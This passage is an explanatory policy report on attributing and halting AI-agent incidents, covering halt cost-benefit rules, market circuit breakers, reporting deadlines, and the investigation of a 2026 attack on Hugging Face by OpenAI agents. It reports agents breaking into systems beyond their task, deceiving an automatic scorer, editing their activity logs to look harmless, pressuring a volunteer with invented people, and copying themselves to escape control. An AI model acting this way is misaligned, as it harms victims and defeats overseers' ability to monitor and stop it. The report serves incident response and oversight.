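The words can mislead people who don't know the scale. In the example, autonomous AI has an 11% probability before the provider replies, so an American analyst would call it "very unlikely". A minister might then dismiss it, but a one in nine chance of an agent that nobody is directing is a good reason to call the provider again. Giving the number alongside the word helps prevent this misunderstanding.

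Analytic confidence is a separate judgment about how well founded a probability is. It depends on the quality and amount of evidence, how independent the sources are, and how much the conclusion relies on assumptions. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two candidates might also give each a 50% chance of winning an election, but with low confidence, because an hour of reading could change the estimate substantially.

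ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse them. For example, Markwayne Mullin said in November that he was 98% confident no adversary had caused the outages. He probably meant there was a 2% chance that one had, but he did not say whether he based this on a thorough search or on the absence of any warning so far. These two grounds would justify very different decisions if another network failed the next day.

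### A two-hour assessment

The official could send the following assessment at 5 a.m., about two hours after the engineers noticed the unusual activity. It uses the invented probabilities from before the provider replied, rounded to the nearest 10% because nothing supports more precision.

> An AI agent is very likely operating the maintenance account (about 90%), most probably because a person is directing it to cause harm (about 80%). There is about a 10% chance that an agent is causing harm that nobody intended, and about a 10% chance that no AI agent is involved. We have moderate confidence in the judgment that an agent is involved, because the logs are detailed but all come from one company. We have low confidence in the judgment that a person is directing it, because we have not seen the agent's instructions and are relying mainly on our assumption that such attacks are more common.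 Finding an instruction to steal data would make human direction almost certain, while a complete record of the agent's task with no such instruction would make autonomous action the leading explanation. Finding a backup program that was using the key by mistake would suggest an ordinary fault. If the provider finds no matching session, our judgment will change very little. We will update this assessment at 5:45 a.m., or immediately if the provider replies or the activity spreads to another system.

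The assessment doesn't recommend an emergency halt, because that decision also depends on the downsides of halting. It does prepare the official's superiors for a change of mind. If the provider's record arrives at half past five and autonomous AI becomes the leading explanation, the official can show that the earlier assessment included it as a possibility.

### How the assessment can go wrong

People often stay too close to the first explanation they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. In the hospital case, the engineers traced the connections to the customer's server early on, so they may already think of the intruder as the customer's agent. The speed of the commands seems to confirm this, though a thief's agent using the same server would be just as fast. Going through the matrix one piece of evidence at a time may help them notice that the speed fits both explanations. They could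 also ask someone who hasn't heard the theory to look at the logs.

The calculation doesn't prevent anchoring, because an analyst who is sure that AI agents never attack without instructions can choose a tiny prior. But other people can at least see the number and challenge it.

Officials may also treat a lack of evidence for an explanation as evidence against it. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, but India then tested them. Heuer advises anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see such evidence if the explanation were true. He distinguishes a disproved explanation, which some evidence contradicts, from an unproven one, which nothing yet supports, and at five o'clock the autonomous AI explanation is only unproven.

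Suppose the provider replies that it has found no matching session, and the official estimates that the search had only a 30% chance of finding one even if an AI agent was responsible. The chance of finding nothing is then 70% if an agent was responsible and 100% if not, so the probability of an agent falls only from 92% to 89%. That small change would not justify concluding that no AI was involved. If the search had a 99% chance of finding the session and still found nothing, the probability would fall to about 10%.

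The official's superiors will probably ask for one answer anyway. If the official names human-directed AI at 5 a.m., there is about a one in five chance that this is wrong, and the responders might spend the next hour looking for an attacker who doesn't exist. Refusing to name anything would also be unhelpful, because the evidence has made both an ordinary fault and an unaided human fairly unlikely. The official can instead say that an AI agent is very likely using the key, and that nobody yet knows whether a person told it to.

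## Whether a halt should wait for attribution

After sending the five o'clock assessment, the official in the hospital case has to decide what to stop. The official could ask the cloud company to cancel the key, ask the provider to suspend the customer's agent, or try to get every agent on the provider's service switched off. The official could also wait until the provider finds the agent's instructions.

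### Reasons to wait

If the cause is an ordinary fault, halting AI systems won't repair it and will give the hospitals a second outage. If the intruder is a person working without AI, the halt won't stop the theft.

A broad halt could also disable the tools that defenders are using. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July 2026 intrusion, and then used an AI model to read its logs. In every run of RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise, Smith and colleagues observed at least some players arguing that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI.

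Suspending the provider's whole service would interrupt many unrelated customers' work, and nobody on the call knows what depends on the service. RAND's players similarly lacked the estimates they wanted of the social and economic effects of emergency measures, and they doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems at all.

The official may also need legal grounds to make a company suspend a service, particularly if most of its customers have done nothing wrong. If the relevant power covers attacks but not accidents, the official has to decide which kind of incident this is before using that power. A mistaken halt could also make companies less willing to cooperate next time.

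### Reasons to act first

An official who waits for attribution may get it after the harm has finished, as happened at Hugging Face.

A halt can also work no matter who gave the orders. If the provider suspends the customer's agent, the agent stops opening databases, whether it was following instructions from a thief or a planted support ticket, or acting without instructions. A thief may return with another tool, but setting it up takes time, which the responders can use to cancel stolen credentials.

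Public health has a precedent for acting on limited evidence. Gomez and colleagues point out that countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Their framework treats the theft of a model's parameters similarly, because the developer may see the theft but not the harm that follows. These rules require a report rather than a shutdown, so a false alarm does much less harm than a mistaken halt.

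In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) warn that AI systems operate faster than people can respond, so in the most serious cases there may be too little time to contain a problem after detecting it.

Both positions are reasonable, but each is most convincing for a different kind of halt. The reasons to wait for attribution justify not switching off an entire provider on a guess, but they don't justify leaving a stolen key working for another hour.

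### Comparing harm with cost

A simple rule can help with halts of any size. Let *h* be the harm per hour if nobody acts, *c* the hourly cost of halting, and *s* the expected share of the harm that a halt would stop. Halting is expected to prevent *s* × *h* of harm each hour, so the official should halt now if that is more than *c*, which means *s* is greater than *c*/*h*.

To estimate *s*, the official multiplies the probability of each explanation by the share of harm that a halt would stop if that explanation were true, then adds the results. This example uses invented numbers for an earlier stage of an investigation, when there is still an even chance that no AI agent is involved.

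| Explanation | Probability | Share of harm stopped | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | 0.15 | 80% | 0.12 |
| Human-directed AI | 0.35 | 50% | 0.175 |
| Ordinary fault or human without AI | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |
| **Expected share of harm stopped** | | | **0.295** |

The share is lower for human-directed AI because the person can continue by other means.

Suppose the harm is $1 million an hour. If the customer uses its agent only for overnight data transfers, suspending it might cost $50,000 an hour, so *c*/*h* is 0.05. The halt prevents an expected $295,000 of harm an hour and is clearly worthwhile. If the agent also schedules operations for several hospitals, suspending it might cost $400,000 an hour. Then *c*/*h* is 0.4, and the halt costs $105,000 an hour more than it is expected to save, even though the official knows just as much about the cause as in the first case.

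The rule also shows when better attribution would change the decision. Once the official is sure that an agent is involved, *s* is between 0.5 and 0.8, so if *c*/*h* is below 0.5, learning whether a person gave the orders cannot change the decision. With the probabilities in the five o'clock assessment (80% human-directed, 10% autonomous), *s* is already 0.48, which is enough to justify even the $400,000 halt.

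An official considering a wide halt should compare it with a narrower one as well as with doing nothing. Suppose an incident is causing $1 million of harm an hour. Suspending one agent would cost $50,000 an hour and prevent 29.5% of the harm, while suspending every agent on the service would cost $400,000 an hour and prevent 45%. The wide halt is better than doing nothing, because it prevents $50,000 more harm an hour than it costs. But it prevents only $155,000 more harm than the narrow halt and costs $350,000 more, so the official should choose the narrow one.

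The calculation assumes that the harm is equally large under every explanation. If an agent would do much more damage than a fault, the official should estimate the harm for each explanation separately. When estimating the downside of a halt, the official should include the time needed to restart whatever it stops.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm can justify a halt that would otherwise be too expensive. Suppose that, besides the $1 million of disruption, there is a 10% chance each hour that the intruder will publish the patient records. If the official values that harm at $20 million, it adds $2 million to the expected hourly harm. The $400,000 halt then has a *c*/*h* of about 0.13, well below 0.295. This comparison assumes that the halt would reduce the risk of publication by the same share as the other harm.

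The $20 million is a moral judgment as much as an estimate, and another official might choose a very different figure. Gomez and colleagues suggest a more structured way to think about irreversibility, by asking whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore the situation in society. The hospitals might manage the first three by suspending the agent, replacing the key and repairing the databases, but they could not make published records private again.

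Halts can also do irreversible harm. If one of the provider's customers uses AI to watch for deteriorating patients, switching it off could lead to deaths, and *c* should include that risk.

### Waiting for one more test

Suppose the provider can run a test that shows within an hour whether an agent is involved. In the earlier example, with the $50,000 halt and no risk of publication, waiting for the result gives up an expected saving of $245,000. There is a 50% chance that no agent is involved and the customer avoids an unnecessary halt, so the test is worth $25,000 for each hour the halt would have lasted. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the halt would have lasted about ten hours or more.

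The official can usually order a halt before the cause is known and lift it if the provider finds no agent. Waiting makes more sense if the halt would destroy evidence or be hard to reverse. The provider should therefore pause the agent and keep its records instead of deleting the session.

The official would not order the $400,000 halt on the current evidence, however, so waiting for the test loses nothing. If the test finds an agent, *s* doubles to 0.59 and the halt becomes worthwhile.

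A narrow halt can also test what is causing the harm. If the provider pauses the customer's agent for five minutes and the database activity stops at once, the agent was probably responsible. If the activity continues, something else may be using the key. The result is not conclusive, because a person directing the agent could notice the pause and either stop work or continue with another tool. But like Cloudflare's switch to older software, the pause may reduce the harm before the cause is known.

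### Market circuit breakers

Officials could make some halt decisions in advance by adopting a cause-neutral trigger, a rule that starts a halt when measured harm or behaviour crosses a limit, whatever the cause. Stock exchanges already use such rules to halt trading.

NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes three trading halts triggered by falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes, though each can do so only once a day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. Nobody first has to establish whether a war, a typing error or a badly designed program caused the fall.

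Individual shares have tighter limits, which regulators introduced after the 2010 Flash Crash. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that most large companies' shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. The limit for most smaller companies is 10%. If Accenture's average price were $40, for example, nobody could buy a share for less than $38, let alone for one cent.

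When the best available price reaches the edge of this range, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders responsible. If they don't, trading in that share stops for five minutes. In 2025 prices reached the edge 97,195 times, but trading stopped only 10,763 times, or about 43 times per trading day. So many halts are tolerable because each one is short and affects only one share.

Exchanges also have to practise halts. NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminds certain member firms that they must take part in at least one industry-wide test a year. An AI provider that has never practised suspending a single customer might find in an emergency that it can only suspend all of them.

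*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices become much more volatile as the market approaches a circuit breaker's limit, making a halt more likely. The researchers call this the "magnet effect" and report that market data support the model's predictions. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the Chinese market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Chen also asked, in an MIT Sloan article, whether regulators needed to pause the market so often during a major economic shock, when prices may need to fall and a pause only postpones the fall.

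The comparison between market halts and AI halts fails in several ways. A share price is a public number that every exchange can check, but no single number measures the harm done by AI agents. The victim usually sees the harm first, but the provider controls the agent. A market can also recover after a pause, whereas pausing an agent does not retrieve patient records that a thief has already copied.

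Intruders can exploit the limits too. If the cloud company suspends any account that opens 100 databases in an hour, an intruder who knows this can open 99. A better trigger might compare an account's activity with its past activity. Gomez and colleagues similarly recommend watching for abnormal changes in the rate or severity of continuing harms, such as psychological harm from chatbots. In the hospital case, the maintenance account had never opened these databases, which was a reason to suspend it even if it opened them slowly.

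Automatic halts may not suit every setting. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider limits of 20% for overnight trading, which the exchanges expect to introduce on 6 December 2026. Trades outside the limits will be forbidden, but reaching a limit won't automatically pause trading. The exchange that lists the share can decide whether to halt trading, while the industry collects data for a permanent system. AI providers could also start by automatically blocking certain actions and letting a person decide whether to halt.

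### Reactor procedures after Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators learned to act in an emergency without first diagnosing its cause after a wrong diagnosis contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a reactor there lost the normal water supply to its steam generators. It shut itself down within seconds, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested there was too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and about half the core melted.

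At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, emergency procedures at nuclear plants mostly required operators to identify the type of accident and then follow the instructions for it. Afterwards, American regulators required better procedures, and the industry developed symptom-based ones. These tell operators to check whether the plant is still performing a few vital functions, such as cooling the core, and to restore any that are failing even if they don't yet know why. Operators can continue the diagnosis at the same time.

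The hospital's engineers could use a similar list: keep patient records private and available to doctors, protect the backups, and control the administrator accounts. If something unidentified is using one of those accounts, the procedure would be to disable the account and do the maintenance another way, without first having to decide whether the user was a thief or an AI agent.

Gruetzemacher cites the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors as a model for AI circuit breakers. At Three Mile Island, the automatic shutdown worked, but the core still melted because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Suspending an AI agent may similarly leave stolen passwords, malicious software or copies of the agent in place. Responders need a way to start a halt and a procedure for what to do afterwards.

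Such procedures are also easier to write for reactors. Engineers know which functions a reactor depends on and can install instruments to measure them, whereas a general-purpose agent can do harm in ways that nobody has listed. An agent can also hide the symptoms, which a reactor can't do. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one agent edited its past activity to look harmless. Finally, reactor operators control the pumps and valves they need, while the hospital's engineers can disable an account but have to persuade another company to suspend the model.

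### Halting in stages

Circuit breakers for a single share and symptom-based procedures both suggest starting with small, reversible steps. The table applies that idea to AI agents, with wider halts requiring more evidence.

| What to stop | How easily people can reverse it | What they should know first |
|---|---|---|
| One key, account or agent session | Usually within minutes | It is doing something it shouldn't |
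| One customer's agents, or one company's test runs | Usually within hours | An agent is probably responsible, and it belongs to this group |
| One model across a provider's service | Quickly in principle, after disrupting many customers | Which model is responsible, and that other copies are likely to do the same |
| Many providers, data centres or networks | Slowly, perhaps with lasting harm | The activity has spread, and narrower halts have failed or cannot work |

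The evidence in the last column is mostly about machines, models and how far the harm has spread. Whether somebody intended the harm matters more for deciding whom to pursue and when to lift the halt than for deciding whether to begin one.

Gruetzemacher's three classes follow the same general principle. Class 2, the widest shutdown, needs "extremely high-confidence verification" and the highest political approval. He admits that this verification may be unlikely to come quickly, so Class 2 could be available only as a last resort or too late. His recommended measures for accidental and adversarial incidents differ but overlap. Both Class 1 lists, for example, include dividing up networks and restricting computing power. Responders who don't know the cause could therefore start with these steps and keep them in place until they have ruled out an adversary.

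The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels are less useful for deciding what to halt. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed them to track the general risk of losing control, using signs such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At Level 0 nobody has observed these signs, and at Level 1 they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in working systems, and Level 3 covers repeated patterns. Level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. People must attribute the behaviour to AI before they can use the levels, which don't identify the system to switch off.

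The levels can also be hard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer 2026 incidents at Level 2, including the one in which an agent invented people to pressure a software volunteer. But it found three warning signs in that case, and the description of Level 4 includes "convergence of three or more indicators in a single case" and evidence of strategic concealment, which would fit the edited activity. Other parts of the description, such as widespread incidents and measurable harm, don't fit, and it is unclear how many parts a case has to meet. This ambiguity is serious in an emergency because the line between reversible and irreversible loss of control falls between Levels 3 and 4.

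The institute ran two exercises, in April and June 2025, in which participants faced a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI company. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the exercises also revealed a gap in knowledge about what losing control would mean. Before an incident, officials would need to agree how to use any scale of warning levels.

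In every run of RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise, players tried to work out who had attacked, and several asked for more investment in rapid attribution. Players also wanted to know whether an AI-enabled attack was accidental or intentional. But they looked for "attribution agnostic" steps too, which they could take without knowing who was responsible. They suggested isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

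Players would have needed evidence about which data centres were affected before isolating them, even if they didn't know who was behind the attack. Isolating a data centre can therefore fit the staged design, though it is a fairly wide halt. Players needed attribution to a person, group or country mainly to decide whether to confront China or work with it. The exercise tested this only in discussion, since nobody had to switch anything off.

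Players were also willing to accept more disruption if they thought another attack might be coming. This is consistent with the halt rule, because a likely second attack increases the expected harm of waiting. But fear of another attack could lead officials to overestimate that harm, which is a good reason to agree on the narrow stages and their triggers beforehand.

### Objections to halting early

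Invented numbers can make a guess look scientific, so officials should test whether plausible errors would change the decision. In the earlier example, if a halt were only half as effective as expected, *s* would fall from 0.295 to about 0.15, and the $50,000 halt would still be worthwhile. The decision on the $400,000 halt is much more sensitive, since that halt would become worthwhile if the hourly harm were $1.4 million instead of $1 million. If a small change reverses the decision, officials should look for a cheaper halt or a better estimate.

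Attackers could also trip a cause-neutral trigger on purpose. A thief might make the hospital's security agent look dangerous so that an automatic halt switches it off. Short halts limit the damage, and defenders can keep backup tools on separate accounts. Exempting security tools altogether would be risky, because an intruder who took over one would escape the trigger. The harm from deliberate false alarms therefore has to count against automatic halts, and no design is likely to eliminate it.

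A more serious objection is that halting in stages may be too slow. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a capable AI system has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. If responders spend that time trying one narrow halt after another, the system could copy itself elsewhere. They can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for each stage. For example, they could move to the next stage if the activity continues for five minutes after they cancel the key. They should also be able to skip stages when there is good evidence of copying. But these measures won't help if the system copies itself before anyone notices, and acting on weaker evidence would mean more mistaken halts.

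Orders can also fail to stop everything they cover. Days after OpenAI staff thought they had shut down the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack, the company found another version still running. With an open-weight model, there may be no company that can stop every copy. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, the second part of the scenario introduced such a model, and governments could not influence it through its developer as they could the first. If the hospital's intruder were using an open-weight model, the provider could not suspend it, but the cloud company could still cancel the maintenance key and isolate the customer's server.

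## Who investigates, and what must be reported when

After the hospital's engineers cancel the maintenance key, the companies involved still have to work out whom to tell. Their reports could help with attribution, because the victim and the model provider each have evidence the other lacks. But that depends on when the reports are due, whether a company must know the cause before it files one, and whether both reports reach the same office.

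### The deadlines

Which rules apply depends on where a company operates and what it does.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the report says about the cause | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to a national market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A likely link to the AI system is enough | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
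| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that have signed it, to the AI Office | From learning of their model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | A likely link to the model is enough | Underlying legal duty since August 2025 |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Organisations in listed sectors, such as hospitals and cloud companies, to a national response team or authority | From awareness: 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notification; final report a month later | The warning says whether they suspect a malicious act; the final report gives the likely root cause | Since October 2024, through national laws |
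| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Why the event qualifies | From January 2027 |
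| US, CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure operators, to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours from reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 from paying a ransom | The methods used, and any suspect they can identify | Once CISA's final rule takes effect |
| US, SEC disclosure rule | Companies listed on the stock market, to the public | Four business days from deciding that an incident is material to investors | Nature, scope and timing, but not who did it | Since December 2023 |

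Article 73 deals with uncertainty most explicitly. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is 15 days. After a death, suspecting such a link is enough, and the first report may be incomplete. The provider can therefore file without knowing whether a person directed the system.

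Under the same article, a provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Pausing an agent would probably be allowed, since that leaves the model unchanged, but retraining the model to see whether the behaviour stops might not be.

Lawyers could argue about when Article 73 starts to apply. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates as the table, 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. But according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments of July 2026 postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in the ninth. Read literally,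 the amendments may have let the reporting duty start in August 2026, as originally planned. This probably makes little difference, because the postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and without those rules a provider has no high-risk system to report on.

Most of the deadlines depend on what somebody at the company knows or has decided. That is fair, since nobody can report an incident they haven't noticed, but it favours companies that don't look. After its July review, Anthropic found a fourth case that was older than the other three. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed other organisations' systems in January 2026, and the company did not discover this until August. A 15-day reporting period would have started about seven months after the event, and would never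 have started if Anthropic had not searched.

None of these reports would reach the official by five in the morning, because even the fastest routine deadline is 24 hours. In an emergency, the official would need companies to call before the rules require it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and important risks, and a report that arrives two weeks later can still serve that purpose.

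### Testing the rules on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the reporting rules, because the victim and the company running the agents did not find each other until a week after the intrusion ended. The test assumes that NIS2 applied to Hugging Face and that the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, applied to OpenAI.

| Company | What might have started the clock | First report due |
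|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 11 July: it detects the intrusion | 12 July for the warning, 14 July for the notification |
| OpenAI | 5 July: it finds that its agents have taken over an internal server | 10 July |
| OpenAI | 19 July: it finds agents breaking into its infrastructure | 24 July |
| OpenAI | 20 July: it matches its evidence with Hugging Face's | 25 July |

Hugging Face's dates depend on how NIS2 is interpreted. The directive covers cloud computing services, so a lawyer would have to decide whether hosting models and datasets counts as one, and then which EU country's authority was responsible. The incident also has to be "significant", which broadly means that it causes or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage. The company also has to say in its warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. On 12 July Hugging Face would reasonably have said yes,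 although it later turned out that nobody had intended the attack.

The choice of date matters more for OpenAI. If the takeover of its internal server on 5 July was a "serious cybersecurity breach", a report was due on 10 July, the day before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production machines. OpenAI could have objected that the breach was inside its own network and that a rebuilt server was running the next day. If the reporting period started only on 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July, and it had already told the public on 21 July.

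It is also unclear whether the code required any report. The legal duty behind it concerns models on the European market. METR attributes about 95% of the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. On a strict reading, the duty could cover only Sol's share, and OpenAI may not have known about that share by the deadline.

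California's SB 53 would probably have required even less. It treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, but METR found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so OpenAI would have had a decent argument for not reporting. If it did have to report, and discovered the incident on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August.

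In Europe, Hugging Face's report would have gone to a national cyber response team and OpenAI's to the AI Office in Brussels. In the United States, they would have gone to CISA and California's Office of Emergency Services, respectively. Someone would have had to forward one report to the office holding the other, but neither report would have contained a reason to do so, because before 20 July Hugging Face could not name the model and OpenAI could not name the victim.

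A shared office could have helped if the reports contained technical details. One clue that eventually connected the two investigations was the name of OpenAI's internal server, which Hugging Face had in its evidence. NIS2 requires the 72-hour notification to include such indicators where available. If OpenAI had reported the server's name on 10 July and Hugging Face had reported it on 14 July, a simple search could have matched the reports six days before the companies made the connection, and five days before OpenAI noticed agents breaking into its own infrastructure. This would have required OpenAI to treat the first takeover as serious and Hugging Face to spot the name within three days.

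Public statements were a poor substitute for a report. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack as late as 24 July. The date is the first item that SB 53 requires in a report. Without it, another AI company that wanted to check whether its own agents had been involved would have had to guess which days to search.

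### Investigators with and without legal powers

Investigating an AI incident is much harder than receiving a report of one, and the several kinds of investigator that could do it have very different powers. People most often propose modelling an AI investigator on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents.

| Investigator | How it gets evidence | Who sets the scope | What it could do within hours |
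|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Can enter sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas | The board, under federal law | Send a team and secure the evidence, but only for transport |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025 | Voluntary cooperation | The government and the board | Very little, since it was set up to review past incidents |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers, and its own tests | The institute and the developers | Advise officials, and test models it can already use |
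| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access to models | The office, under the AI Act | Take a report and ask questions; formal demands take longer |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | What OpenAI agreed to provide | OpenAI | Very little without an agreement in place |

The NTSB keeps a team on call day and night. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, which gives the facts found so far but doesn't state a cause. The final report often takes one to two years. An investigator of AI incidents could copy this timetable, because other companies need to know early which flaw the agents used but can wait much longer to learn why.

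The NTSB also can't fine anyone, and American courts can't use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so airlines and manufacturers have less reason to hide what they know. Manufacturers take part in the investigations because they understand their own aircraft best. The EU's AI Office can require a company to hand over documents and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but unlike the NTSB, it can also seek fines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendments expanded the office's enforcement role. If a company asks the AI Office for help in the first hours of an incident, the office may later penalise it.

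The NTSB rule most relevant to attribution gives the FBI priority over the board if the US attorney general decides that an accident may have been an intentional crime. In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, and many people suspected a bomb or a missile. The FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's for 16 months and found no evidence of a crime. In its final report, in 2000, the board concluded that a fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit.

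So the suspected cause helps decide who leads the investigation, even though the investigation is meant to find that cause. This problem is worse with AI incidents. Police would normally pursue a human attacker, and a cloud company's engineers would normally deal with an ordinary fault, but no body in the United States has powers like the NTSB's to investigate harm that an AI agent caused without instructions. Even if one did, officials in the hospital case could not choose the right investigator at five o'clock. It would be better for police and technical investigators to preserve the evidence together and decide later who leads.

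Outside investigators without legal powers can still help correct a company's account of an incident, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did. In 2023 hackers linked to China read American officials' email using a signing key stolen from Microsoft. That September, Microsoft said in a post that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump. The board asked about this, and in March 2024 Microsoft corrected the post to say that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The board's report, published the next month, called the intrusion preventable.

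The board was useful because it could question a company's account of its own failure, and Microsoft cooperated. But its review took about seven months, and the government could end its work at any time. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were reviewing another Chinese campaign, this one against American telephone companies.

### The terms at OpenAI

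OpenAI chose its own investigators after the Hugging Face attack. It says it worked with external advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. It also gave access to METR and Redwood. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report and the two research groups released a separate 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

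METR had just proposed how such investigations should work in a July post, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted AI companies to log every incident in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Under the proposal, investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned fix would address it.

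Investigators need extensive access to trace a model's behaviour to its training. METR wanted them to run the models to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations, search the training data for earlier incidents, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The most thorough investigation would also retrain a model without part of its data to test whether that part had caused the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

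METR and Redwood got the narrower kind. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents with the attack. METR lists the seven questions they could answer, which covered:

- the models involved
- their prompts and instructions
- the sequence of events
- the agents' reasoning
- any concealment
- any collaboration between agents
- whether the test itself had contributed, a question OpenAI asked them to add

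The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

The researchers also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible as part of an emergency halt, but it made the most direct experiments impossible. A company could halt a model and still allow these experiments by keeping a copy that investigators can run on isolated machines, although the reluctance to restart this model was understandable after what happened at OpenAI.

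OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also withheld some context about how it had trained and used the main model. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether important information was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text explicitly said so.

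METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. The credits are a fairly minor concern, because METR spent them on analysing the evidence and could not have read so much of it without them.

### Whether this was independent enough

Critics thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some objected that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and no outsider was investigating that. Others said the report wasn't independent, because the company under investigation could edit it and could decline to invite the same people next time. They wanted a law requiring companies to accept a neutral investigator who controls the report after any sufficiently serious incident.

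The researchers defended the arrangement as an excellent precedent. OpenAI had planned to host them on its premises for two days, and invited them back twice when they said the data was incomplete. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their own report is not an endorsement of OpenAI's. Without them, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents were thinking.

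Both sides have a point, but they are mostly judging different parts of the work. The answers about the agents' behaviour help with attribution even under these terms. For example, the researchers reported that the agents were instructed to use only one specific flaw in each target and would fail if they used another approach. OpenAI had been criticised for not publishing the prompt, and the researchers' account is much better evidence than the company's word alone that nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

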